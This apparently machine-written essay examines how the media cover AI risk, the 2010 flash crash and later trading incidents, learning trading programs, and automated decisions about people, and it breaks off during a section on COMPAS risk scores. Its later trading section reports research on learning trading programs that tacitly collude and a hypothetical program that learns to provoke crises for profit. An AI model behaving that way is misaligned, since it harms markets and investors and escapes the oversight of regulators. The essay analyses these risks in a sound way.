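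Doglu (2026) reports in *AI Reputation in Media*, an article in a public relations trade publication, that CARMA found the share of positive articles fell from 47 per cent in the first half of the year to 32 per cent in the third quarter. Fear and concern made up 38 per cent of the emotional signals that CARMA identified in September and excitement 32 per cent, the first time in CARMA's series that fear had exceeded excitement. Articles that presented AI as a risk or harm rose from 28 per cent of coverage in 2025 to 41 per cent.

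Many reporters who would once have written an enthusiastic article seem to have added some doubts to it rather than turned against AI. The share of balanced articles rose from 12 to 32 per cent, while the share that were neither positive nor balanced fell from 41 to 36 per cent. Opportunity remained the more common frame, at 59 per cent.

Doglu attributes much of this shift to the Hugging Face incident, after which reporters could write about people losing control of AI as an event rather than only a possibility. CARMA found that the coverage focused first on cybersecurity, then widened to systems that people could not control. However, the tone had started to change earlier. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* reports that signs of trust in AI coverage had already fallen from 35 per cent in 2025 to 26 per cent in the first half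 of 2026. CARMA's quarterly figures cannot separate the incident's effect from this trend, and Doglu repeats them without an independent check.

Other recent studies cover narrower kinds of news. For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers hand-coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and judged 47 per cent positive and 32 per cent neutral. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American daily newspapers, found that coverage was cautious in tone and paid more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculation about the future.

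Several studies also suggest that most coverage explains little. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 21,773 items about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024, including news articles, press releases and social media posts. The tone was generally positive and became more so. The risks mentioned were usually about incorrect information, and few writers explained that a language model generates new text instead of looking up an answer. A reader who doesn't know this may think a false answer is a rare glitch.

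Russian-language coverage is similarly thin. Mail.ru's *Медиатренды в ИИ* ("Media trends in AI") summarises an analysis of 4,700 news items published between May 2025 and May 2026. Only a third touched on a specific topic within AI. About a quarter of that third concerned AI agents and related tools, and coverage of agents had grown very fast. The analysis did not count how many items discussed risks.

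### Older findings and how well they have lasted

News coverage mixed hope and worry about AI long before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of New York Times coverage in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and found that discussion of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. They also found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for benefits in areas such as healthcare, as *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes. Their data ended in 2016, so companies' warnings about chatbots cannot have created this concern, though they may have strengthened it.

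In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined British news about AI. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy.

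Companies still dominate the news about AI. In CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, which covers 12,000 articles from 2025, ChatGPT alone appears in 36 per cent of global AI coverage. Later evidence on the political division is more mixed. Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023, and in the American articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, the right wrote about discrimination more often than the left did.

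### How coverage can be both positive and alarmist

People who call AI news alarmist and people who call it uncritical can both find figures to support them. In the 27-country sample, GPT-4o found no negative effect of AI in 62 per cent of the articles. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent of the articles about harm, or fewer than 3 per cent of all the AI articles. A researcher who collects only articles about risk will find much more worry than one who includes every product launch.

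The tone of coverage also varies with its subject. Piper and Pearman found that North American AI news was most negative in articles about politics and rather negative in those about the media, entertainment and law, but generally more positive in those about healthcare, finance and computer chips. Readers of a newspaper's politics pages could therefore get quite a different impression of AI from readers of its business pages.

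Headlines can also be more alarming than the articles under them. *What They're Not Telling You About ChatGPT* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) examined only headlines and found that warnings of impending danger were a leading theme. An editor has about a dozen words to attract a reader and will often choose the most dramatic claim, even if the reporter quotes people who disagree with it. Many people see only the headline, so a count based on full articles may describe text they never read. Testing whether alarming headlines change their beliefs requires experiments.

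Results depend on how the question is worded, even when the same firm does the counting. For 2025, CARMA classed 72 per cent of coverage as presenting AI as an opportunity. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* gives CARMA's figure for optimistic coverage as 57 per cent. The two figures can differ because an article can describe an opportunity without being optimistic that anyone will take it.

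These counts rule out some common claims, such as that most AI coverage before 2025 was about killer machines. They cannot show whether the media exaggerate or understate the danger, because whether 7 per cent of harm stories seems too many or too few depends on how likely the reader thinks human extinction is in the coming decades.

### Who supplies the stories

Much AI news begins with an announcement. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* quotes Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, on how seldom reporters follow up on whether a product worked, gained users or solved a problem. By the time anyone could answer, the company and its competitors have announced something else, and editors prefer what is new.

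In the same article, the media researcher Felix Simon says that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, focus on big releases, and underestimate the effects AI already has. Charlie Warzel, a writer at The Atlantic, adds that journalists all rush to cover whatever fills their social media feeds. These are experienced observers' impressions rather than counts, but they agree with what Brennen and colleagues measured in 2018.

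Relying on companies as sources usually makes coverage more favourable. *Disappointment or hype?* found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. If a reporter also calls an academic or a customer, the article is more likely to mention a problem with the tool.

Companies can also be the source of frightening stories. Warzel points out that prominent people in the industry have told the public that their products would put most people out of work, and that reporters could hardly ignore this. The public also learned of the Hugging Face incident from disclosures by the two companies involved. An increase in alarming news therefore doesn't prove that journalists have become more independent of the industry.

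### Warnings as advertising

Some critics suspect that AI companies warn of doom to advertise their products. A chief executive who says his technology could end civilisation also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Talk of a distant catastrophe can also draw attention away from issues he could be sued over now, such as biased decisions or copyright. If a government responds with expensive safety rules, a large company can afford to follow them more easily than a small competitor.

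Anthropic has presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety, so it should have benefited if fear improved a company's press. But in CARMA's 2025 sample, it received only 4 per cent of the coverage of AI companies, compared with 22 per cent for OpenAI, and its coverage was not much more positive than that of its main rivals. This is weak evidence against the charge, because Anthropic might have had even less coverage without its warnings, and companies may care more about impressing investors and officials than about press coverage.

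Many of the people who warn about AI risk have no product to sell, which counts against the claim that AI companies invented the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers freely. Critics can answer that companies find even sincere warnings useful. That may be right, but it is a much weaker claim.

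The motive also doesn't settle whether the warning is true. A man who sells smoke alarms profits from people's fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. To show that a particular warning was a sales technique, a critic would need something like an internal plan or an investor presentation that described it as one. He would still need evidence about AI to show that the warning was false.

### Campaigners and donors

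Other critics blame campaigners more than companies. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose book *The Techlash* is about the earlier backlash against social media, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the panic about AI has been far more extreme. When she asked AI journalists why, one said that AI could potentially do much more than Facebook ever could, and another said that few transformative technologies had seemed to carry an existential risk.

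Campaigners try to influence the news by writing open letters, offering experts for interview and publishing reports with alarming figures near the top. They probably did not control coverage between 2022 and 2024, because existential risk appeared in only 7 per cent of articles about harm, and the Future of Life Institute found pictures of the Terminator attached to every article about its work. They may still have had a smaller influence, since nobody knows what the percentage would have been without their campaigns. They might also concentrate on the few newspapers that politicians read, which an average over 27 countries would not show.

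Reporters may compare AI with other grave threats without encouragement from campaigners. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of three newspapers, all of which compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. The researchers warn against dismissing such coverage as hype, and argue that journalists help to create a drama around AI and become actors in it. On this account, a reporter who wants to convey how serious something is uses the most serious comparison available. The general gloom that Piper and Pearman found in North American news would have a similar effect.

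Horvathova, in a dissertation for the London School of Economics, is more suspicious of British articles about existential risk. She reads them as helping to construct a technological myth with roots in science fiction, and asks who promotes it and whose views it leaves out. Those are reasonable questions about any news story, but a warning can resemble science fiction and suit powerful people and still be correct.

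The influence of money is the hardest part of the dispute to assess. If a donor who fears human extinction pays a reporter's salary, readers may reasonably wonder whether the reporter will favor the donor's views. They may wonder the same about a publisher that earns money from an AI company. Grant records and newsrooms' disclosures can establish who paid, but not whether the payment changed an article, since donors are likely to choose reporters who already care about the subject. A fair test would compare the sources quoted and risks mentioned by funded reporters and by unfunded colleagues who covered the same events. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI, so there is still no proof that grants have led to alarming coverage or that they have had no effect.

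In *AI #189*, a newsletter that takes the dangers of advanced AI very seriously, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that opponents attack anyone associated with AI safety instead of answering their arguments. He says the main target is effective altruism, a movement about how to do the most good, many of whose members worry about AI. He is a partisan in this quarrel, so he isn't a neutral judge of who is being unfair. He is right that an argument doesn't become false because of who makes it or who paid for it, but a newspaper reader who has no time to check the argument still has good reason to ask who is behind it.

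## Automated traders blamed for market crashes: the stories and the investigations

Exchanges record orders and trades, so when somebody blames a computer program for a crash, investigators can often check what it did. Few other stories about AI can be checked this way. Algorithmic trading is buying and selling by computer programs that follow set or learned rules. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that holds positions very briefly and depends on speed. Both became widely known after 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Any very fast fall and recovery is now called a flash crash. Since then, a novelist, many reporters, two regulators and federal prosecutors have given different accounts of what caused the 2010 crash.

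### Three stories about trading machines

Robert Harris set his thriller *The Fear Index* (2011) on the day of the crash. Its hero, Alexander Hoffmann, is a physicist who left CERN to run a hedge fund for rich clients. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *The Fear Index and Frankenstein Finance* describes his invention, VIXAL-4, as a machine-learning program that trades automatically. The Week says the program manipulates markets to profit from investors' panic, and compares it with HAL. The Washington Times (2012) recounts a scene in which Hoffmann's clients are surprised that the program has taken a huge position in a successful airline. Then one of the airline's planes crashes and the share price plummets.

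Nobody at the fund chooses these trades, and the profits give everyone a reason to leave the program running. By the time Hoffmann tries to destroy it, it has already moved beyond his reach. Harris portrays him as guilty, like Frankenstein, for building it in the first place.

According to Commonweal, Harris told an interviewer that real firms had already used programs like the one he imagined to search business news for signs of worry and trade on them. He also admitted to "Gothic flights of fantasy" in his acknowledgments, according to a Financial Times review quoted by the publisher Penguin. Some journalists paid more attention to the realism than to this admission. The Independent's *Robert Harris* called him perhaps the writer best equipped to make a mass audience appreciate the risks of automated markets.

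In Jodie Foster's film *Money Monster* (2016), a company loses $800 million of its investors' money and blames a glitch in its trading algorithm. A man who has lost his savings takes a television presenter hostage and demands a better explanation. The programmer who wrote the algorithm insists that it could not have made such a trade by itself. The chief executive had secretly gambled the money on the outcome of a miners' strike, and he blamed the algorithm because few people would understand it well enough to argue.

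In Charles Stross's satirical novel *Accelerando* (2005), the hero hides his property in a network of software-run companies that trade ownership of one another too fast for any court to follow. Later in the book, the descendants of such software run an economy that ordinary people cannot understand or join. The law can treat a real company as a person even when it is hard to find a human who is responsible for its actions, and Stross exaggerates this.

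The three stories differ on who is responsible. In Harris's story the machine makes the decisions, in Foster's film a man makes them and blames a machine, and in Stross's satire nobody can find out who made them.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The report centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on, or protect themselves against, changes in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The E-mini trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

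News about European government debt had unsettled investors, and by 2.30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was already down about 2.5 per cent. Buyers were also becoming scarce. The value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2.32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself in case the shares it owned fell further. It used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Within the previous year the company had made a sale at least as large, using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

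The rule was risky because volume does not measure how many people want to buy. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program with a 9 per cent target sells 900 in the next. If they exchange 40,000, it sells 3,600, whether new investors have arrived or a few traders have passed the same 1,000 contracts around 40 times.

The program's own sales could also raise the volume it responded to. Suppose other investors trade a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each contract they buy from the program four times within the minute. The program's first 900 contracts then produce 4,500 contracts of trading, because each one changes hands five times. Total volume rises to 14,500, so the program sells 1,305 in the next minute. Volume levels off at about 18,000 contracts a minute, since each round adds less than the last. With eleven resales instead of four, each round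 adds more than the last, and selling accelerates until the program has nothing left to sell or the market runs out of buyers.

The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) described the real mechanism clearly but called it a "negative feedback loop". Engineers would call it positive feedback, because each step strengthens the next. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. The selling program had no negative feedback, such as a rule to sell less as the price fell.

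Fast traders were among the first buyers of the program's contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell about 3 per cent. After that they mostly traded with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume, but their combined net holding grew by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in those seconds, and the waiting orders to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's figure.

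At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in the peer-reviewed version of their study of the crash, published in 2017, that the safeguard takes effect when a cascade of orders would otherwise push the price outside a range the exchange has set in advance. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The market then reopens with an auction like the one that begins each day. On 6 May, buyers returned during the pause. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

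The selling program kept selling until about 2.51, while prices were rising rapidly. It sold about 35,000 contracts by the bottom of the crash and more than that during the recovery. A program like VIXAL-4, which profits from panic, would have been buying at that point. The figures also show that heavy selling alone was not enough to cause a crash, because the market absorbed the second half of the order once buyers returned.

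A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2.45. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could judge whether to continue. Some staff suspected faulty data, and others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade, and a few shares sold for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

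Handing control back to people thus made this part of the crash worse, while pausing the whole E-mini market helped end the other part. The Economist sensibly concluded that stopping trading everywhere at once gives traders time to think, but uncoordinated stops can do harm.

### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identified the account behind every trade in the E-mini. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour on the day of the crash and the three days before it. Only 16 qualified as high-frequency traders, but they accounted for about a third of the trading on the three earlier days.

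The groups that bought and sold all day were not prepared to hold many contracts for long. The 16 fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers held at most 1,500, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the relationship between the fast traders' buying and price changes stayed the same during the crash. The programs were following their usual strategy, which had become harmful in those market conditions.

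The 2014 version of the paper concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. They often took the last few contracts at a given price ahead of slower investors, which moved the price a little sooner. This has little effect on the market's direction on a calm day, but it can speed up a fall that has already begun.

The study is the most detailed evidence about the fast traders, but it does not independently confirm the official account of the trigger, because the regulators relied partly on its first draft and its researchers had worked for one of those regulators as employees or contractors. The data also covered completed trades but not cancelled orders, which later became important in the argument about Navinder Sarao, a trader in London.

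### The explanations in the press

Reporters had to explain the crash before anyone had the records. *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash* (Borch, 2016) follows the coverage almost minute by minute. At 3.22 p.m., less than 40 minutes after the market hit bottom, writers on the Wall Street Journal's website were asking what had happened. Their first posts raised computerised trading, a technical glitch and a "fat-finger trade" (a typing error) as possible causes, but did not claim to know the answer. By 4.15 one of the paper's journalists had used the name "Flash Crash".

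In the best-known version of the typing-error theory, someone trying to sell millions of shares typed "billion" instead. Genova suggests in *No-Brainer* that this theory and the suspicion of a cyberattack were both more comforting than the truth, because a firm can correct a mistake and a government can pursue an attacker. The E-mini was already falling steeply at 2.41, about four minutes before individual shares began to collapse, so an error in an order for one company's shares could not have started the crash. Waddell & Reed placed its large order intentionally.

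The cyberattack theory has even less support. The regulators could explain the selling by trades from known firms' accounts, without an intruder. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, said that its systems had worked properly all day and that the 75,000 contracts were genuine hedging. The company had an interest in saying so, but the regulators agreed that the order was a hedge.

A technical fault may have contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of some trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 were increasingly delayed, starting at about the same time as the crash. When the delays reached 90 seconds, the system started to label the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders who saw stale prices might reasonably have stopped trading. But heavy trading can also cause delays, and Aldrich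 and colleagues had not established which came first.

When the regulators published their findings, many journalists blamed the trading program. Headlines included CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) and Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*. In the most colourful account, WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, the writer called the selling algorithm "the face of evil behind the crash". FOW, a trade publication, ran a plainer and more accurate headline, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which mentioned both the size of the order and the state of the market.

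The software did what its user had asked, so "rogue algorithm" is a poor description of it. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), Barclays Capital had supplied the program, but Waddell & Reed had set its parameters. Somebody at Waddell & Reed therefore chose a rule with no limit on price, on a day when the market was already nervous. The company replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the E-mini that day and had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney.

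The first part of that reply is a little evasive, since no other trader had made so large a net change in its E-mini position in a single day that year. The second part is plausible, because the program accounted for fewer than half of the roughly 80,000 contracts that long-term sellers sold between 2.32 and 2.45. These figures support Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, who said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

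### The trader in his parents' house

In April 2015 British police arrested Sarao, who had traded from his parents' home on the outskirts of London. American authorities accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel. Large sell orders can make other traders expect a fall and lower their own prices, and the spoofer can then profit from the movement. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in November 2016.

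Sarao's plea established what he had done, but not how it affected the market on 6 May. Aldrich and colleagues tested the effect using millisecond data on the whole order book, which lists the orders waiting at each price. They found a large build-up of sell orders in the hour before the crash, which fitted the accusation, but these orders were well away from the current price. On a variety of days, they found little or no relationship between similar imbalances and later price changes. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, and thought the mutual fund's order and the nervous market were enough to explain it.

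Analysis by the government's own experts suggested that large order imbalances far from the current price do affect later prices. Aldrich and colleagues also conceded that they could not exclude an indirect effect, in which some trading programs might have watched those distant orders and left the market because of them. Nobody outside the firms concerned knew how the programs worked, and the day's trading cannot be rerun without Sarao.

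Both sides might be partly right if the market was so fragile that many small actions could have set off a fall. Sarao would then be one of many contributors, and a crash might still have happened without him, on that day or another. The newspapers' picture of a man in a suburban bedroom who brought down Wall Street is accurate only if the crash would not have happened without his orders, and nobody has shown that.

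The story also affects what people think needs fixing. They may want better policing if they blame a rogue trader, or limits on software if they blame a rogue algorithm. The official account supports less dramatic remedies, including coordinated pauses across exchanges, an end to stub quotes and some attention to price when a firm makes a sale as large as $4 billion.

### How serious was it?

The crash was frightening, but it seems to have done little lasting financial damage. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, estimated that it had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders, instructions to sell automatically when a price falls to a chosen level. Assuming for illustration that those orders sold at 10 per cent below the day's closing prices, she put the investors' losses at more than $200 million. BlackRock, a very large asset manager, surveyed 380 financial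 advisers and found that most had suffered little, mainly because of the cancelled trades.

Some later writers made the event sound bigger or stranger than it was. Davis (2011), who used Harris's novel in *The Spectator* to warn about computer-driven trading, wrote that share indices fell by more than 9 per cent in 15 minutes. That was roughly the total fall since the previous day's close. The indices had already lost more than 4 per cent before the sudden plunge, which took off another 5 or 6 per cent. In *Flash Boys* (2014), a bestselling book about high-frequency trading, Michael Lewis wrote that the market fell "for no obvious reason", although the regulators had published a detailed explanation in 2010.

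In interviews held mostly in 2016, Borch spoke to about 30 people who worked in automated trading, and none described the crash as a trauma. One trader preferred to talk about the "Flash Recovery". People who earn their living from such programs are unlikely to exaggerate the harm the programs do, so their calm is weak evidence. Borch thinks the crash still interests the public because it combined two old fears, of machines beyond human control and of crowds that sweep individuals along.

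The press arguably also understated the problem by treating the crash as an isolated event. Physicists and data analysts searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for moves of at least 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in the same direction. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day by Borch's calculation. Most of these moves affected one share very briefly and cost most investors nothing. The findings suggest that very fast swings were routine in automated markets, but not that each was a near-disaster.

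Investors may also have lost some trust. Schapiro cited a survey in which fewer than half of the responding professional investors had confidence in the structure of the market. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, a June 2010 survey found that more than 80 per cent of American advisers to ordinary investors blamed the turmoil on heavy reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. The official findings appeared three months later. The advisers may have been drawing on experience, but most had no way to examine the trades, and newspapers were already widely reporting suspicions about automated trading.

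### Old code, a false tweet and the crash of 1987

Discussions of runaway trading programs often mention two later events together, although they had little in common. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC later established that staff had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a signal meant to activate the new software instead activated an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier.

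The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. An earlier change to the code had disconnected the part that counted the shares, so the function went on sending orders indefinitely. Knight's engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. The failure was clerical and did not involve software that learned or had ambitions. A written checklist and a second person to check the installation might have prevented it.

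On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American share prices dropped within moments and recovered within minutes, as soon as reporters and officials denied the story. In this case the trading software probably worked as its owners intended. Programs that scan news for alarming words could react before anyone had checked the report, and other programs could respond to the falling price alone. Human traders also sold, and it is uncertain how much of the fall they caused.

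The two cases call for different precautions, better software testing at Knight and better passwords at the Associated Press. The false tweet is the closer match for *The Fear Index*, since some of the programs were probably trading on fear in the news. But the programs were reacting to the false news rather than creating it, and only the hackers planned anything.

Journalists had also blamed computers long before high-frequency trading existed. On 19 October 1987 the American stock market fell by about 23 per cent. Much of the blame went to "program trading", which used computers to trade whole collections of shares, and particularly to portfolio insurance. Investors using this strategy limit their losses by selling futures as share prices fall. If many investors do this, their sales push prices down further, which triggers more selling. A presidential task force documented very large sales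 by portfolio insurers during the crash.

Portfolio insurance also created a feedback loop in 1987, but it differed from the one in 2010. Portfolio insurers sold because the price was falling, whereas Waddell & Reed's program ignored the price and sold faster because trading was busy. The American programs cannot fully explain the 1987 crash. As Borch notes, 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20 per cent, and program trading was rare in many of them. American selling may have spread panic abroad, but panic could spread without computers. The 1987 crash was slower than the one in 2010 but did far more damage, because prices stayed down for weeks and months.

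Genova observes that people framed the 2010 crash as a crisis of automation, which implied that human judgement would have prevented it. But firms had automated trading to avoid errors of human judgement, and the 1987 crash gives little reason to think people would have stayed calm.

### Where the stories match the record

The table compares two of the stories with the two best-documented cases.

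| Feature | *The Fear Index* | *Money Monster* | Crash of 6 May 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The program seeks profit from panic | An executive gambles in secret | A fund wanted protection against losses | Nobody wanted the trades |
| Learning | Drives the plot | Plays no part | None in the selling program | None |
| Speed | A crisis within a day | A sudden loss | A few minutes | 45 minutes |
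| Interaction | One program outwits the market | Irrelevant | Many programs reacted to each other's trades | Old code ignored orders it had already filled |
| Human choices | Hoffmann builds the program | The executive makes the trade | The fund set no limit on price | Staff missed one server |
| Who gets the blame | The machine and its maker | The algorithm, falsely | Algorithms first, then Sarao | The firm |

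Harris was most accurate about speed and people's dependence on systems they cannot follow, and least accurate about intention. In the real cases, the programs that did the damage were only carrying out simple instructions, and no single program controlled the rest. The danger in 2010 came from the combination of programs that each made sense to their owners. This is difficult to film because the audience would have to watch thousands of reasonable decisions add up to a bad result.

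*Money Monster* pays less attention to technology but treats responsibility better. In the film, an executive blames an algorithm to hide his fraud. There is no evidence that Waddell & Reed used its program to hide a fraud. But a headline with an algorithm as its subject can have some of the same effect as the executive's excuse, even if nobody asked the reporter to write it that way, because it leaves out the people who chose and configured the software.

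Blaming one person can also be a way to avoid asking whether the market itself is sound, because the authorities can then deal with the crash by prosecuting him. Aldrich and colleagues point out that if a small trader like Sarao could crash the market, it would be alarmingly fragile, and arresting him would not make it any stronger.

### Traders that learn

The selling program in the 2010 crash could not learn, so the crash is weak evidence of what a real VIXAL-4 might do. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, considered that question in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He imagined trading programs that use neural networks to choose strategies as well as carry them out, and stressed that he was describing a possible future, not anything he saw in the market.

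His first worry was that such programs would become too similar. In his example, a program called Val predicts prices better than human traders. Investors move their money to Val, the human traders leave, and rival firms copy whatever design works best. The market becomes more efficient in normal times but loses the variety that would help it cope with a shock. When something happens that was not in the training data, many programs might make the same mistake at once.

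Hall had seen people herd in a similar way. In the 1990s the hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel prizewinners, made money using advanced mathematics, and banks hurried to imitate it. After the Russian financial crisis of 1998 the fund nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Herding can therefore happen without learning systems, but Hall claimed that they could encourage it, since there would be little financial reason to back an unusual model once everyone agreed on the best one. He acknowledged that a more varied result was also possible.

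He also worried about sudden errors. Researchers have found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. A tiny change in prices might similarly turn a program's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A supervisor would struggle to tell whether the program had made a mistake or detected something real.

His other main concern was that a program's incentives might conflict with the public's. Some traders make money by predicting other people's forced sales, and sell an already cheap asset because they expect its price to fall further. A program that learned this strategy could amplify a shock. In an April 2025 report, the Bank of England went further and considered whether a program might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Guardian ran the story under a headline that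 AI software could create a market crisis for profit, which is very nearly the plot of *The Fear Index*. The headline included the word "could", but someone who read only the headline might not have realised that the Bank was describing a possibility and had not caught a program doing this.

Automated traders might also collude tacitly, keeping their profits high without ever agreeing to do so. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had learning programs trade in a simulated market, with no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate. The programs still came to trade less aggressively than they would have under real competition. In some conditions, each program learned that undercutting the others would bring retaliation. In others, the programs got a few bad results from aggressive trading, wrongly learned that it was never profitable, and stopped trying it.

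Bloomberg reported in 2025 that "dumb" AI bots collude to rig markets. "Dumb" conveyed the surprising finding that the programs did not need to be clever to collude. But "rig" suggested a plot, and the headline's present tense made a simulation sound like news from a real exchange. Real markets have far more participants than the simulation, and their rules and conditions change while the programs are learning. The simulation shows that programs can collude without intent, which regulators would find hard to prosecute because the laws they enforce generally require an agreement. No one knows how often this happens in real markets, if at all.

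There is less evidence from real markets. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund reported that exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed funds took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more during the March 2020 market turmoil. This is consistent with the fear that they would amplify stress, but the funds were few and small, and managers who want to trade often may be more likely to use AI.

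Firms also have their own reasons for caution. Hall understood that some used neural networks to look for new trading signals, then put the results into simpler, more predictable programs. One developer told Borch in 2016 that many people were reluctant to rely on machine learning because it was hard to know whether a model was going wrong once it stopped being intuitive. This reluctance may weaken if a bolder rival starts to make more money.

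Hall recommended extensive testing, limits on losses and an off switch. He also ruled out the excuse used in *Money Monster*. He argued that "the buck stops with the manager", who is responsible for the consequences of choosing a complex program over a simple one.

No official inquiry seems to have traced a market crash to a program that learned its own strategy. If such a program did cause a crash, the investigation could be harder than the 2010 flash crash investigation. Regulators needed almost five months for that one, even with access to the trading records, but they could state the selling program's rule in one sentence. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers may have no rule that anyone can write down, which would give reporters, prosecutors and company spokesmen more room to tell the story they prefer.

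## Automated decisions about people: press investigations, a television drama and the record

The crash of 2010 mostly cost firms and investors money. When a court or a benefits office relies on software, a mistake can put someone in prison or leave a family in debt for years. Often nobody corrects the mistake unless the person affected can prove it.

### How an office makes an automated decision

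An automated decision about a person usually starts with records, such as tax returns, arrests or answers to a questionnaire. A program applies a rule or formula to them and produces a result, often a score. The score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold for acting on it. Suppose a benefits office scores 10,000 claims for possible fraud but has enough staff to check only 500. Its managers will probably set the threshold so that 500 claims fall above it. The number of people under suspicion then depends on the staff budget, not on the amount of fraud.

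An official may then review each case above the threshold. She probably has many other files to review and little idea how the program produced the score. If she overrules the score and is wrong, she will have to explain herself, whereas if she follows it she can point to the score. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily "automation bias". Finally, the office writes to the person, who has to show that the result is wrong, often without knowing how the program works or still having the necessary documents.

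Screen fiction about dangerous machines usually leaves out the officials and procedures around them. Skynet doesn't need an official to approve its missiles, and Bowman has no formal way to appeal HAL's decisions. Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil* (1985) is an exception. An insect falls into a printer and changes the name "Tuttle" to "Buttle" on a form, the police seize the wrong man, and a civil servant later visits his widow to give her a refund. The printer has no intelligence, and the harm comes from officials who believe the form.

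### Risk scores in American courts

In 2013 Paul Zilly came before a Wisconsin judge for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, had rated Zilly a high risk for future violence. He rejected the agreement and sent Zilly to state prison for two years. On appeal, one of the program's creators testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

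ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported Zilly's case in *Machine Bias* in May 2016. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using 137 items, none of them about race. Some items come from criminal records and others from questions to the defendant, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

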